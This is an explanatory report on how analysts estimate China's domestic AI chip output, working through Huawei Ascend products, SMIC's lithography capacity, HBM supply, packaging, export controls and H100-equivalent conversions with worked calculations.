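# Estimating China's domestic AI chip output from lithography, memory and packaging

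## The chips, the companies and the export controls

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that training and running AI models require. China's largest designer of such chips is Huawei, which sells them under the name Ascend and relies on SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, to produce their silicon. Neither the government nor the two companies publish how many AI chips China makes in a year, and Huawei releases only partial figures. In September 2026 its rotating chairman, David Wang, said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many AI chips into one, to more than 370 customers, but he gave no breakdown (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The supernode that Huawei launched in 2025 takes up to 384 chips, so 1,000 full ones would hold 384,000. Nobody outside the company knows how many supernodes it shipped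 full, or how many more chips it shipped in single cards and ordinary servers.

Analysts therefore estimate the supply of chip inputs and calculate how many finished chips that supply would allow. The results vary a good deal, and they matter for policy. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department put China's output that year at the low end of the public estimates, yet in December the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations.

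### How an AI chip is made

Chip manufacture begins with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A factory, or fab, builds circuits on it layer by layer. For each layer, a lithography machine (a scanner) shines light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and chemical steps then remove or add material where the pattern allows. After dozens of layers, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, and a saw cuts it into pieces called dies. The logic die does the computing. According to Epoch AI, a research group that models chip production, a single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power in one chip place several dies side by side.

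The logic die needs a constant supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM). To make an HBM stack, a memory maker thins dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM), stacks them vertically and connects them through tiny metal-filled holes in the silicon. The stack exchanges data with the logic die over a thousand or more parallel wires, which are far too numerous and too fine for a circuit board. The packaging company therefore sets the logic dies and the stacks close together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that carries wiring but does no computing. The finished assembly, called the package, is what a customer buys as one chip.

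Die yield is the share of logic dies on a wafer that work well enough to sell, and packaging yield is the share of assembled packages that work. Each failed package wastes more than a failed die, because the good logic and memory inside it are usually lost too.

Counting inputs is useful because a package needs them in fixed proportions. Huawei's Ascend 910C takes two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so before packaging losses:

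packages = the smaller of (logic dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Huawei has 1,000 good logic dies and 2,400 memory stacks. The dies are enough for 500 packages, but the memory is enough for only 300, so Huawei can build 300 packages and has 400 dies left over. Memory is then the binding constraint, and making more logic dies would not raise output until more memory arrived.

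### DUV, EUV and SMIC's processes

The fineness of the circuits depends on the light. A standard formula gives the smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k₁ is a process factor that engineers can lower to about 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, the older method, uses 193 nm light and a film of water under the lens, which raises NA to 1.35. Its smallest half-pitch is therefore 0.3 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35, or about 43 nm. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nm light at an NA of 0.33, which gives about 12 nm. The tightest wiring on a "7 nm-class" chip has a half-pitch of roughly 20 nm, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure but a DUV machine cannot. ("7 nm" is a trade name for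 a generation of technology and matches no dimension on the chip.)

SMIC has no EUV machines, so it uses multipatterning. It splits the pattern of a layer into two or more sparser patterns, prints and etches the first, then prints the next in the gaps. Every additional pass takes scanner time and must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, so the fab finishes fewer wafers per machine and spoils more of them. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judge that the NXT:1980, a DUV scanner that the Dutch company ASML may still sell into China, is fully capable of 7 nm-class logic, and probably of something finer at a higher cost. The lack of EUV therefore lowers SMIC's output of good wafers and raises their cost, but does not stop SMIC from making them.

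SMIC has made the dies of the 910C on N+2, its second-generation 7 nm-class process. Epoch AI expects it to use N+3, the denser successor, for both the Ascend 950 and the 960. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips, so SMIC fits about half as much circuitry into the same area. The next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. Huawei itself does not expect to catch up soon. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote to the company's annual conference, Xu (2025) repeated his earlier warning that mainland China will trail in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time".

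### Who makes what

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, writes their software and builds the systems around them. SMIC makes the logic dies, but it also uses its advanced lines to make Huawei's Kirin phone processors, whose small dies yield better than Ascend's large ones, and chips for Cambricon, a rival Chinese designer whose products are popular with ByteDance. An estimate of Ascend output therefore depends on the share of SMIC's wafers that goes to Ascend, which no one publishes. Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues expect these to free capacity at SMIC for customers like Cambricon, which would raise China's total AI chip output even if Ascend output did not increase.

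Much of the silicon in the Ascend chips sold so far came from TSMC, not SMIC. TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, in breach of US export rules. According to Epoch AI, an intermediary called Sophgo bought roughly $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers on Huawei's behalf. The memory came largely from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic and Korean HBM. Other accounts of the 910C, including the specification page *ascend 910*, name SMIC as the maker of its dies. Both can be right, since Patel and colleagues count dies from both companies in their production figures. The teardown shows where one chip's parts came from, but not the proportions across several hundred thousand others.

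China's own memory industry is at an earlier stage. CXMT is the largest domestic DRAM maker and the main hope for Chinese HBM, with the smaller XMC behind it. At the end of October 2026, CXMT was still up to two months away from starting production of HBM3E, a more advanced type of HBM (Popa 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). A month later, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba all want a share of CXMT's output. Packaging looks stronger. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, though some of them are now also starting to stack CXMT's memory.

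### The Ascend chips

Five products account for nearly all the estimates. The die areas below are Epoch AI's approximate figures. The 910B uses one die, and the 910C uses two of the same die.

| Chip | Logic dies | Area of each | Memory | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | about 665 mm² | HBM, 64 GB | Most of 2024's shipments |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | about 665 mm² | HBM, 128 GB in eight stacks | Most of 2025's shipments |
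| Ascend 950PR | 2 | about 400 mm² | Huawei's HiBL 1.0, 128 or 112 GB | First quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | about 400 mm² | Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 HBM, 144 or 96 GB in four stacks | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | Not published | Not published | Reportedly HiZQ, 288 GB | Planned for first quarter of 2027 |

The two 950 chips share a logic die but differ in memory, a choice that Epoch AI attributes to the shortage of HBM. Each also has two input-output dies, which handle connections to other chips and do not count as logic dies here. HiBL is Huawei's brand name for a memory that Xu calls a low-cost HBM and that Epoch AI thinks is closer to the memory in phones and laptops.

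The newer dies in the table are smaller. A 910C contains 2 × 665 = 1,330 mm² of logic, while a 950 contains only about 800 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, because a small die is less likely to contain a defect and Huawei now depends on SMIC far more than it did. McGuire notes that the 950 chips also have a lower rated processing performance than the 910C. He suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make advanced chips at scale, and that most or even all of the earlier 910B and 910C dies may have come from TSMC. The smaller dies are consistent with both explanations, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

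The 288 GB given for the 960DT comes from press reports, including ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). It matches what Huawei planned the year before, when it said the Ascend 960 would have twice the memory of the 950 (2 × 144 = 288).

The dates in the last column mark the start of availability and do not indicate volume. A card built on the 950PR went on sale on 20 March 2026. Huawei's cloud division set 30 September as the launch date for its Ascend 950 service in China, as TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports. The first computing cluster based on the 950DT began operating in November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The 960DT's date calls for caution. Huawei has moved it forward by three quarters,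 from the end of 2027 to the beginning, but in early December 2026 the company asked prospective buyers to supply their own HBM, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM*.

### The controls that created the chokepoints

These inputs are scarce because of US and allied export controls. The earliest important control was on EUV machines, which only ASML makes. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has withheld the licence ASML needs to ship them to China, so SMIC has to rely on DUV and multipatterning.

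On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of both chips and the tools for making them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that the chip rule used thresholds for processing power and the speed of links between chips to bar processors at or above the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 product. This gave Chinese AI companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips. The tool rule limited the equipment that fabs making advanced logic in China could import. American rules also forbid Chinese firms to have advanced AI chips made abroad, for instance at TSMC, so they can lawfully make them only in Chinese fabs, with the equipment those fabs can get.

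Memory was the last input to come under export controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Until then Chinese buyers could legally order HBM from South Korea, and in the weeks between the two dates they bought as much as they could. That stockpile is the main reason Ascend output in 2025 is a poor measure of what China can make from its own parts.

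### Who makes the estimates

Governments probably have the most information about chip production but explain their estimates the least. The Commerce Department handles export licences for chipmaking tools and can draw on intelligence reports, but officials seldom show their working when they give a production figure. Think tanks fill some of the gap by talking to people. CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) drew on government and industry sources, including previously private information, for its account of Huawei and SMIC. McGuire instead multiplied the specifications in Huawei's published roadmap by production volumes he assumed, once at the high end of public estimates and once at double that.

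Research groups such as SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI model the supply chain. SemiAnalysis tracks equipment purchases, wafer capacity and memory shipments, and sells much of the detail to subscribers. Epoch AI publishes its inputs, so readers can change them and see how the estimate changes. Some of its methods are clever but unreliable. For example, it estimates smuggled HBM by looking for unexplained jumps in the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung products, and it calls the result highly speculative. Investment banks cover SMIC as a listed company and question its suppliers and customers, but SMIC's accounts do not show how many wafers went to Huawei's Ascend chips. Nvidia knows which Chinese orders it is losing, but it has a commercial interest in portraying Huawei as strong, because that supports the case for letting Nvidia sell more to China.

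The figures from these sources differ in how they were obtained as well as in size. Some are observed, like the maker's marks inside an opened chip. Others are reported, like Huawei's statement of the 950DT's memory, or modelled, meaning calculated from other figures. Many are assumed, including McGuire's production volumes and Epoch AI's view that 80 percent of the stockpiled HBM went to Huawei. The estimators also use one another's work. Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's HBM wafers from SemiAnalysis, and McGuire cites SemiAnalysis too, so two published estimates may agree because they share an input, in which case they are not two separate pieces of evidence.

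## What a production figure counts

Press reports and official statements use the word "chips" for six different quantities, and in a given year the largest can be several times the smallest.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Capacity | What a factory could make in a given period if it had every other input it needed |
| Good dies | Logic dies that pass testing, before anyone joins them to memory |
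| Finished packages | Working chips, complete with logic dies and memory |
| Shipments | Packages that have gone to customers or to Huawei's own data centres |
| Company target | The dies or packages a company intends to make |
| H100-equivalents | The computing speed of all the packages together, expressed as a number of Nvidia H100s |

### Dies and packages

Huawei's plan for 2026, as Bloomberg described it in a story carried in Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025), contains both a die count and a package count. The company intended to make about 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 units of a new chip with four dies, and to raise Ascend output to as many as 1.6 million dies. The figures fit together exactly:

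600,000 × 2 dies = 1,200,000 dies

100,000 × 4 dies = 400,000 dies

total = 1,600,000 dies in 700,000 packages

Reading the 1.6 million dies as finished chips overstates the plan by a factor of 2.3. The figure may also overstate the number of logic dies. The new chip was probably the 950DT, which Huawei had scheduled for the same quarter and which has two logic dies and two input-output dies. If Bloomberg's sources counted all four, the plan needed only 1.4 million logic dies.

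Chinese buyers had procured about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910C packages at eight stacks each. Those packages would need about 3.2 million dies. The package count happens to match the separate figure of 1.6 million dies, and Forkast conflates the two. It gives 1.6 million dies as the ceiling on Ascend production but derives that number from the 13 million stacks.

The number of packages a batch of dies yields also depends on the product. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* divides the 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC into 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs, for a total of 1.85 million packages. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* assigns a similar number of dies, about 3 million, entirely to 910Cs and arrives at 1.4 to 1.5 million packages. The two package counts differ by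 about a quarter, mostly because of the assumed product mix.

### Capacity, targets and shipments

The US Commerce Department's low figure for 2025 referred to capacity. Swarajya, an Indian magazine, quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler telling Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gave this as the number of chips Huawei would be able to make. The change is slight, but it drops "at or below", so an upper limit reads like a forecast.

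Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascends in 2025, after allowing for a shortage of HBM. Their figure for what the foundries could supply was much higher. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* misreports the 805,000 as foundry capacity and adds that the HBM shortage prevents Huawei from reaching it. A reader who relied on that report would deduct for the memory shortage twice.

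Capacity figures have also reached policymakers. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a press report that officials had considered estimates of Huawei's 910C capacity when they decided to allow H200 sales. Those estimates put capacity at "a few million" in 2026. Even if Huawei could make enough logic dies for that many chips, a memory shortage could limit it to a few hundred thousand finished ones. It is unclear from the letter whether the officials had allowed for that.

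Company targets are statements of what a company intends to make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei is aiming for roughly 750,000 950PRs in 2026. Epoch AI uses the same number in its estimate for the year, so half of its total of 1.5 million is a reported target, and each chip by which Huawei falls short would lower the true total by one. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, but one customer's plan doesn't indicate how many Huawei has made.

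Shipments come closest to a count of finished chips. The market research firm IDC estimates that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Shipments differ from production by the change in the maker's inventory. For Huawei the difference is probably small now, because demand exceeds what it can make. The Straits Times reports that Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent and blamed tight component supply.

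A more important question is whether the count includes chips that a designer keeps for itself. In 2025 Huawei told customers that it had 200,000 910Cs to sell and was keeping about 100,000 for its own cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects, according to Gulf News. A count of outside sales alone would miss about a third of the total. A count may also include chips that are not yet in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of the largest designers' output, is meant to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not a data centre has switched them on.

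### The production rule

With packaging included, the rule for turning inputs into finished chips is:

packages = packaging yield × the smallest of (good dies ÷ dies per package), (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package) and (packaging starts)

Packaging starts are the number of assemblies the packaging lines can begin in the period. The yield is outside the bracket because it applies to every assembly, whichever input is scarce.

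In a hypothetical year, Huawei makes only 910Cs. It has 2.4 million good dies, 2 million HBM stacks and capacity for 600,000 packaging starts, and 80 percent of assemblies work. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make 2 million stacks in 2026, and the 80 percent is Epoch AI's assumption. The die and packaging figures are invented.

dies: 2,400,000 ÷ 2 = 1,200,000

HBM: 2,000,000 ÷ 8 = 250,000

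packaging starts: 600,000

packages = 0.8 × 250,000 = 200,000

If SMIC doubles the supply of dies, the first line rises to 2.4 million, but output stays at 200,000. If smugglers bring in another 800,000 HBM stacks, the second line rises to 350,000 and output to 280,000. More memory keeps raising output until Huawei has 4.8 million stacks, enough for 600,000 assemblies. Beyond that, the packaging lines are full and more memory doesn't raise output.

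The inputs can support very different numbers of chips. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could supply enough logic dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, not counting the dies TSMC had made. They still put Huawei's total at 805,000 because there was not enough HBM. For 2026 they forecast about 300,000 Ascends using only Chinese memory, compared with more than 5 million if there were enough memory for every logic die. On those numbers, a better yield at SMIC would not have raised the year's output of HBM-based chips.

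The rule has to be applied to each product separately, and the products compete for the inputs they share. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses no true HBM, so the calculation for that chip has to use the supply of a different kind of memory. Spare logic dies that can't be used in 910Cs can then go into 950PRs, if they are of the right design.

An analyst who knows which input limits output can skip the calculations for the others. Epoch AI does this in its projections to 2028, which assume that HBM is the limit throughout. It notes that the projections would be upper bounds if logic or packaging ran out first.

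### Opening stocks

The inputs in the rule are the amounts available during the year, and some of them may be left over from earlier years:

available = opening stock + this year's production + this year's imports

Stockpiles have been decisive for Huawei. An estimate based on Chinese HBM production in 2025 would give almost no 910Cs, yet Huawei made hundreds of thousands by drawing on what Patel and colleagues call its "banks" of TSMC dies and foreign memory.

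Huawei can use a stockpile only once, so any estimate that covers two years has to subtract what the first year consumed. Epoch AI does this before it carries the remaining HBM into 2026. Surplus inputs also carry over. Dies that SMIC made in 2025 but could not match with memory join the opening stock for 2026. They raise the limit that logic dies set on that year's output, though memory may be even scarcer by then.

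Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Gulf News, the people who described the plan said it included dies in Huawei's inventory, as well as internal estimates of yield. Some of those dies may therefore have been made before 2026, and possibly in Taiwan, so the figure does not measure what SMIC was going to produce that year.

### Exit rates and production delays

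Analysts usually quote capacity as the monthly rate at the end of a year, called the exit rate. Multiplying that rate by twelve overstates how many wafers a growing factory started that year, though the error is modest for an established line. Patel and colleagues conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. If the second figure is also an exit rate and growth is steady, the 2026 average is 52,500 wafers a month, and using 60,000 overstates the year's total by 14 percent.

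The error is much larger for Chinese HBM because production is starting from almost nothing. Epoch AI interprets SemiAnalysis's estimates for CXMT as exit rates of 5,000 HBM wafers a month for 2025 and 30,000 for 2026, and assumes five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the chip. These two adjustments together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output from domestic HBM by a factor of four.

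A rough reconstruction shows how the cut gets so big. Multiplying the exit rate by twelve gives 30,000 × 12 = 360,000 wafers. If capacity instead climbs in a straight line from 5,000 to 30,000, it averages 17,500 a month, and the year's total is 210,000. With the five-month delay, only wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026 can become chips in 2026:

August to December 2025, at 5,000 a month: 25,000

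January to July 2026, rising from 5,000 to about 19,600 a month: about 86,000

total: about 111,000 wafers

That is smaller than 360,000 by a factor of 3.2. If capacity grows by a constant percentage each month, so that most of the increase comes late in the year, the total is about 79,000 and the factor is 4.5. Epoch AI's factor of four lies between the two. Most of the wafers missing from the 2026 total go into chips finished in 2027, which is one reason forecasts for that year rise so steeply.

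Logic takes longer than memory. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that SMIC needs around eight months from wafer start to a finished, packaged Ascend, against about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The extra passes of multipatterning probably account for some of the difference. At that pace, a logic wafer started in May becomes a finished chip the following January, so new SMIC capacity that opens in the second half of a year adds nothing to that year's finished chips. The logic and memory delays overlap because the wafers are made in parallel. For a chip to be finished at the end of December, SMIC has to start the logic wafer around the end of April and CXMT the memory wafer around the end of July.

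### H100-equivalents

A count of packages treats a 910B and a 950DT as equals. To add up unlike chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak speed ÷ the H100's peak speed)

Speed here means arithmetic operations per second on numbers stored in 8 bits, a format Epoch AI chose because AI companies now use it widely. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations a second and an Ascend 950 about 1,000 trillion, so the Ascend 950 has 0.505 times the speed of an H100. The 910C does not natively support the usual 8-bit format (FP8), so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where the H100 reaches 989 trillion. The 910C's published 16-bit speed is 780 or 800 trillion, depending on the source (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*), or about 0.8 times that of the H100.

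Epoch AI's modelled mix for 2026 has 1.07 million 950s of both types and 430,000 910Cs:

1,070,000 × 0.505 = about 540,000

430,000 × 0.79 = about 340,000

total = about 880,000 H100-equivalents

Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents changes the growth rate as well as the total. You et al. estimate Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents. From 2025 to 2026, the number of chips rises by almost 90 percent but their combined computing speed rises by only about two-thirds, because the new 950 is weaker on this measure than the 910C it replaces.

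Part of that weakness comes from the choice of number format. The 950 can also run 4-bit calculations at twice its 8-bit speed, while the H100 has no native 4-bit mode. For a model that runs well in 4 bits, a 950 would match an H100 on paper, and the 2026 total would be above 1.4 million. This may be why Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and its successor, the H200, while Epoch AI rates it at half an H100.

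The measure also leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the logic die. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes a second and the 950DT moves 4, yet both count as 0.505 of an H100 because they share a logic die. A language model repeatedly reads its parameters from memory as it writes an answer, so the 950DT is much better for that work. Counting only Ascends with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output is nearly 200 times Huawei's in computing speed but only 71 times in bandwidth.

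ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses H100-equivalents but warns against relying on operations per second alone. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative index for inference (running trained models) that accounts for memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures cover the whole AI chip market, so they do not show how Ascend chips would fare.

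A production figure also leaves out networking. The total is the same whether 384 chips work as one machine or sit in separate servers, although Huawei builds its larger systems to make up for weak individual chips. The House Select Committee on China concedes that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 beats Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 on a single-server benchmark, but with more than five times as many chips.

Software probably lowers the performance of Huawei's chips further, since its programming tools are less mature than Nvidia's and leave more of the hardware idle. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. The specifications imply about 80 percent. Applying the 60 percent figure to the 430,000 910Cs would reduce the 2026 total by about 80,000, to roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents, before any similar discount for the 950s.

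## From imported lithography machines to wafers

SMIC prints its most advanced chips on imported DUV immersion scanners, so the number of suitable machines in China limits how many wafers it can process. Nearly all of them come from ASML, which has 98.7 percent of the immersion market according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Nikon, the other supplier, sold 11 immersion machines in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, as Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports. The number of scanners ASML has sent to China is therefore a fairly good estimate of the size of the fleet.

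### Counting the machines

ASML publishes its sales by region and its sales by type of machine, but not the two together. Outsiders can see how many immersion scanners it shipped worldwide and how much of its revenue came from China, and have to infer how many of the scanners went there. A congressional investigation closed part of this gap. For the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the body also known as the House Select Committee on China obtained data from ASML and four other large toolmakers. It gives China's share of ASML's lithography sales, counted in machines:

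| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry (older machines without the water film) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China accounted for 36 percent of ASML's revenue in 2024, much less than its share of immersion scanner shipments, because the expensive EUV machines all went elsewhere. Multiplying ASML's total immersion shipments by the revenue share would miss about half of the scanners that China received.

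Multiplying the committee's percentages by the worldwide total gives the number of machines. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines* reports that ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion systems in 2026, the same as in 2025. If the 2024 total was similar, China's share was 0.70 × 130, or about 91. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026) cites an analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft with a similar figure, up to 90 DUV scanners a year. Both figures may well rest on the same ASML data, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

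For 2025 there is no unit share, but a rough one can come from revenue. HardverFokusz.hu gives China's share of ASML's revenue as 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. (The 41 percent is higher than the committee's 36 probably because it counts only machines, while the committee's figure also includes servicing.) If the immersion share fell in the same proportion:

0.70 × 33 ÷ 41 = 0.56

0.56 × 130 = about 73 machines in 2025

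If worldwide shipments were also 130 machines in each of the earlier years, the four-year total is about 257 (34 + 59 + 91 + 73). That is probably somewhat high, since ASML shipped fewer scanners in 2022.

The total fits reasonably well with an estimate of the whole fleet. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who has worked in semiconductor lithography for 30 years, estimates that 350 immersion scanners are operating in China, including those in foreign-owned factories. The remaining hundred or so would be machines delivered before 2022 or during 2026. In 2023 the head of ASML's China business gave a much larger figure of around 1,400 ASML machines installed in the country, as TechPowerUp reported, but that included dry scanners and measuring equipment.

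Customs records are a second source of evidence. Chinese customs publishes imports by tariff code, country of origin, port of entry and the province where the importer is registered. The average value per machine helps distinguish immersion scanners from dry machines, which cost far less. By @lithos_graphein's figures, 350 immersion scanners are worth more than $25 billion, or over $71 million each. If Guangdong province recorded ten Dutch lithography machines in a month at an average of $70 million, an analyst could reasonably infer that a factory in or near Shenzhen had received immersion scanners. That inference could be wrong, because a trading company may import a machine for a factory in another province, and a factory can move a machine after it clears customs.

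Toolmakers' revenue data show who the buyers were, which customs records don't. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the five toolmakers together earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. ASML alone sold $2.98 billion worth of goods and services in 2024 to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list. These sales may have been legal, since Dutch exports mostly fall outside US licensing rules, but they show that being on the list had not cut those companies off from lithography.

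China accounted for about 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company expects about 20 percent for the full year. If ASML's total sales are equal in the two halves, China's share in the second has to be about 24 percent. ASML's finance chief said in July that the additional Chinese demand comes mainly from domestic makers of logic chips, according to *ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%* (宁, 2026). Scanner deliveries to China may have fallen less steeply since 2025 than China's share of sales, because ASML's sales to the rest of the world have grown.

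### Which machines can make AI chips

In late 2023 the Dutch government stopped ASML from exporting its three best immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, to China. The next model down, the NXT:1980i, needs a licence only for certain advanced factories, such as SMIC South, where SMIC has its 7 nm lines. Other Chinese factories can buy it without one, officially to make older kinds of chip. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, while orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

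SemiAnalysis has pointed out that the 1980i can make 7 nm-class logic. The legal distinction therefore depends on where a scanner is installed, and any 1980i in China could in principle print Ascend dies if its owner moved it or changed what the factory makes. China also still has the better machines it bought before the ban. An analyst estimating an upper limit on wafers would have to count both the 1980i scanners and these better machines.

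### From machines to wafers

The number of wafers that a group of scanners can process is:

wafers per month = machines × wafers per hour × hours × utilisation ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

The final division is necessary because "wafers per hour" here means passes per hour, and each wafer goes through the scanner many times. In each pass, the scanner exposes one pattern across one wafer.

Take one machine that exposes 250 wafers an hour, a month of 720 hours (30 days of 24) and utilisation of 70 percent:

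250 × 720 × 0.70 = 126,000 passes a month

With 36 immersion exposures per wafer:

126,000 ÷ 36 = 3,500 finished wafers a month

SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC at the end of 2025, 45,000 wafers a month, would then need 45,000 ÷ 3,500, or about 13 machines.

Apart from the length of the month, these inputs are assumptions, though the number of exposures has some published support. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process needs roughly 19 multipatterning masks without EUV, against about 10 with it, from the transistors up to the second layer of wiring. Each mask requires a separate exposure, so 19 is a minimum. The other 17 exposures in the example are an allowance for higher wiring layers and anything else too fine for a dry scanner.

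The 70 percent is also easy to confuse with SMIC's published utilisation rate, which was 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). SMIC's rate divides the wafers it processed across all its factories by the number it says they can handle, which already allows for maintenance and other normal stops. Putting 93.7 percent into the formula would raise the result by a third, to about 4,700 wafers per machine, by wrongly assuming that strong demand means scanners hardly ever stop.

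The other assumptions could be wrong by a lot without changing the conclusion:

| Case (all inputs assumed) | Wafers per hour | Utilisation | Exposures per wafer | Wafers per machine per month | Machines for 45,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 250 | 70% | 36 | 3,500 | 13 |
| Slow exposure | 150 | 70% | 36 | 2,100 | 22 |
| Slow, often idle, more exposures | 150 | 50% | 50 | 1,080 | 42 |

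Even in the last case, SMIC would need only 42 scanners, 12 percent of the estimated 350. If the entire fleet worked on 7 nm-class wafers, it could process 378,000 a month at the lowest rate in the table and 1.2 million at the highest, or 8 and 27 times SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC. The ceiling set by the machine count is therefore too loose to show whether the true figure is 20,000, 45,000 or 90,000 wafers a month, the range that matters for Ascend output.

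### Why the ceiling is so loose

Most of the imported immersion scanners make chips other than advanced logic. They print 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure, and China has greatly expanded its production of those chips. Memory production uses many more of the scanners. Tom's Hardware expects CXMT to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and CXMT's newer DRAM needs immersion multipatterning because the company, like SMIC, has no EUV machines. If each DRAM wafer took 15 immersion exposures, a figure chosen only for illustration, and each machine made 126,000 exposures a month, CXMT would need 350,000 × 15 ÷ 126,000, or about 42 machines. That is three times as many as SMIC's advanced lines need in the worked example. Allocating the whole fleet would require this calculation for every large factory in China, with an exposure count for each process, and nobody publishes those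 counts.

Some imported machines may not yet be in use. Export controls usually take effect after months of warning, and Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies using that time to order years' worth of equipment. Companies often have longer to order Dutch and Japanese tools, because those governments have tended to match American controls six months later or not at all. A scanner bought this way appears in ASML's sales at once but may spend a year or more in storage while its factory is built. Sales therefore precede capacity by an unknown interval, which probably lengthened during the buying rush of 2023 and 2024.

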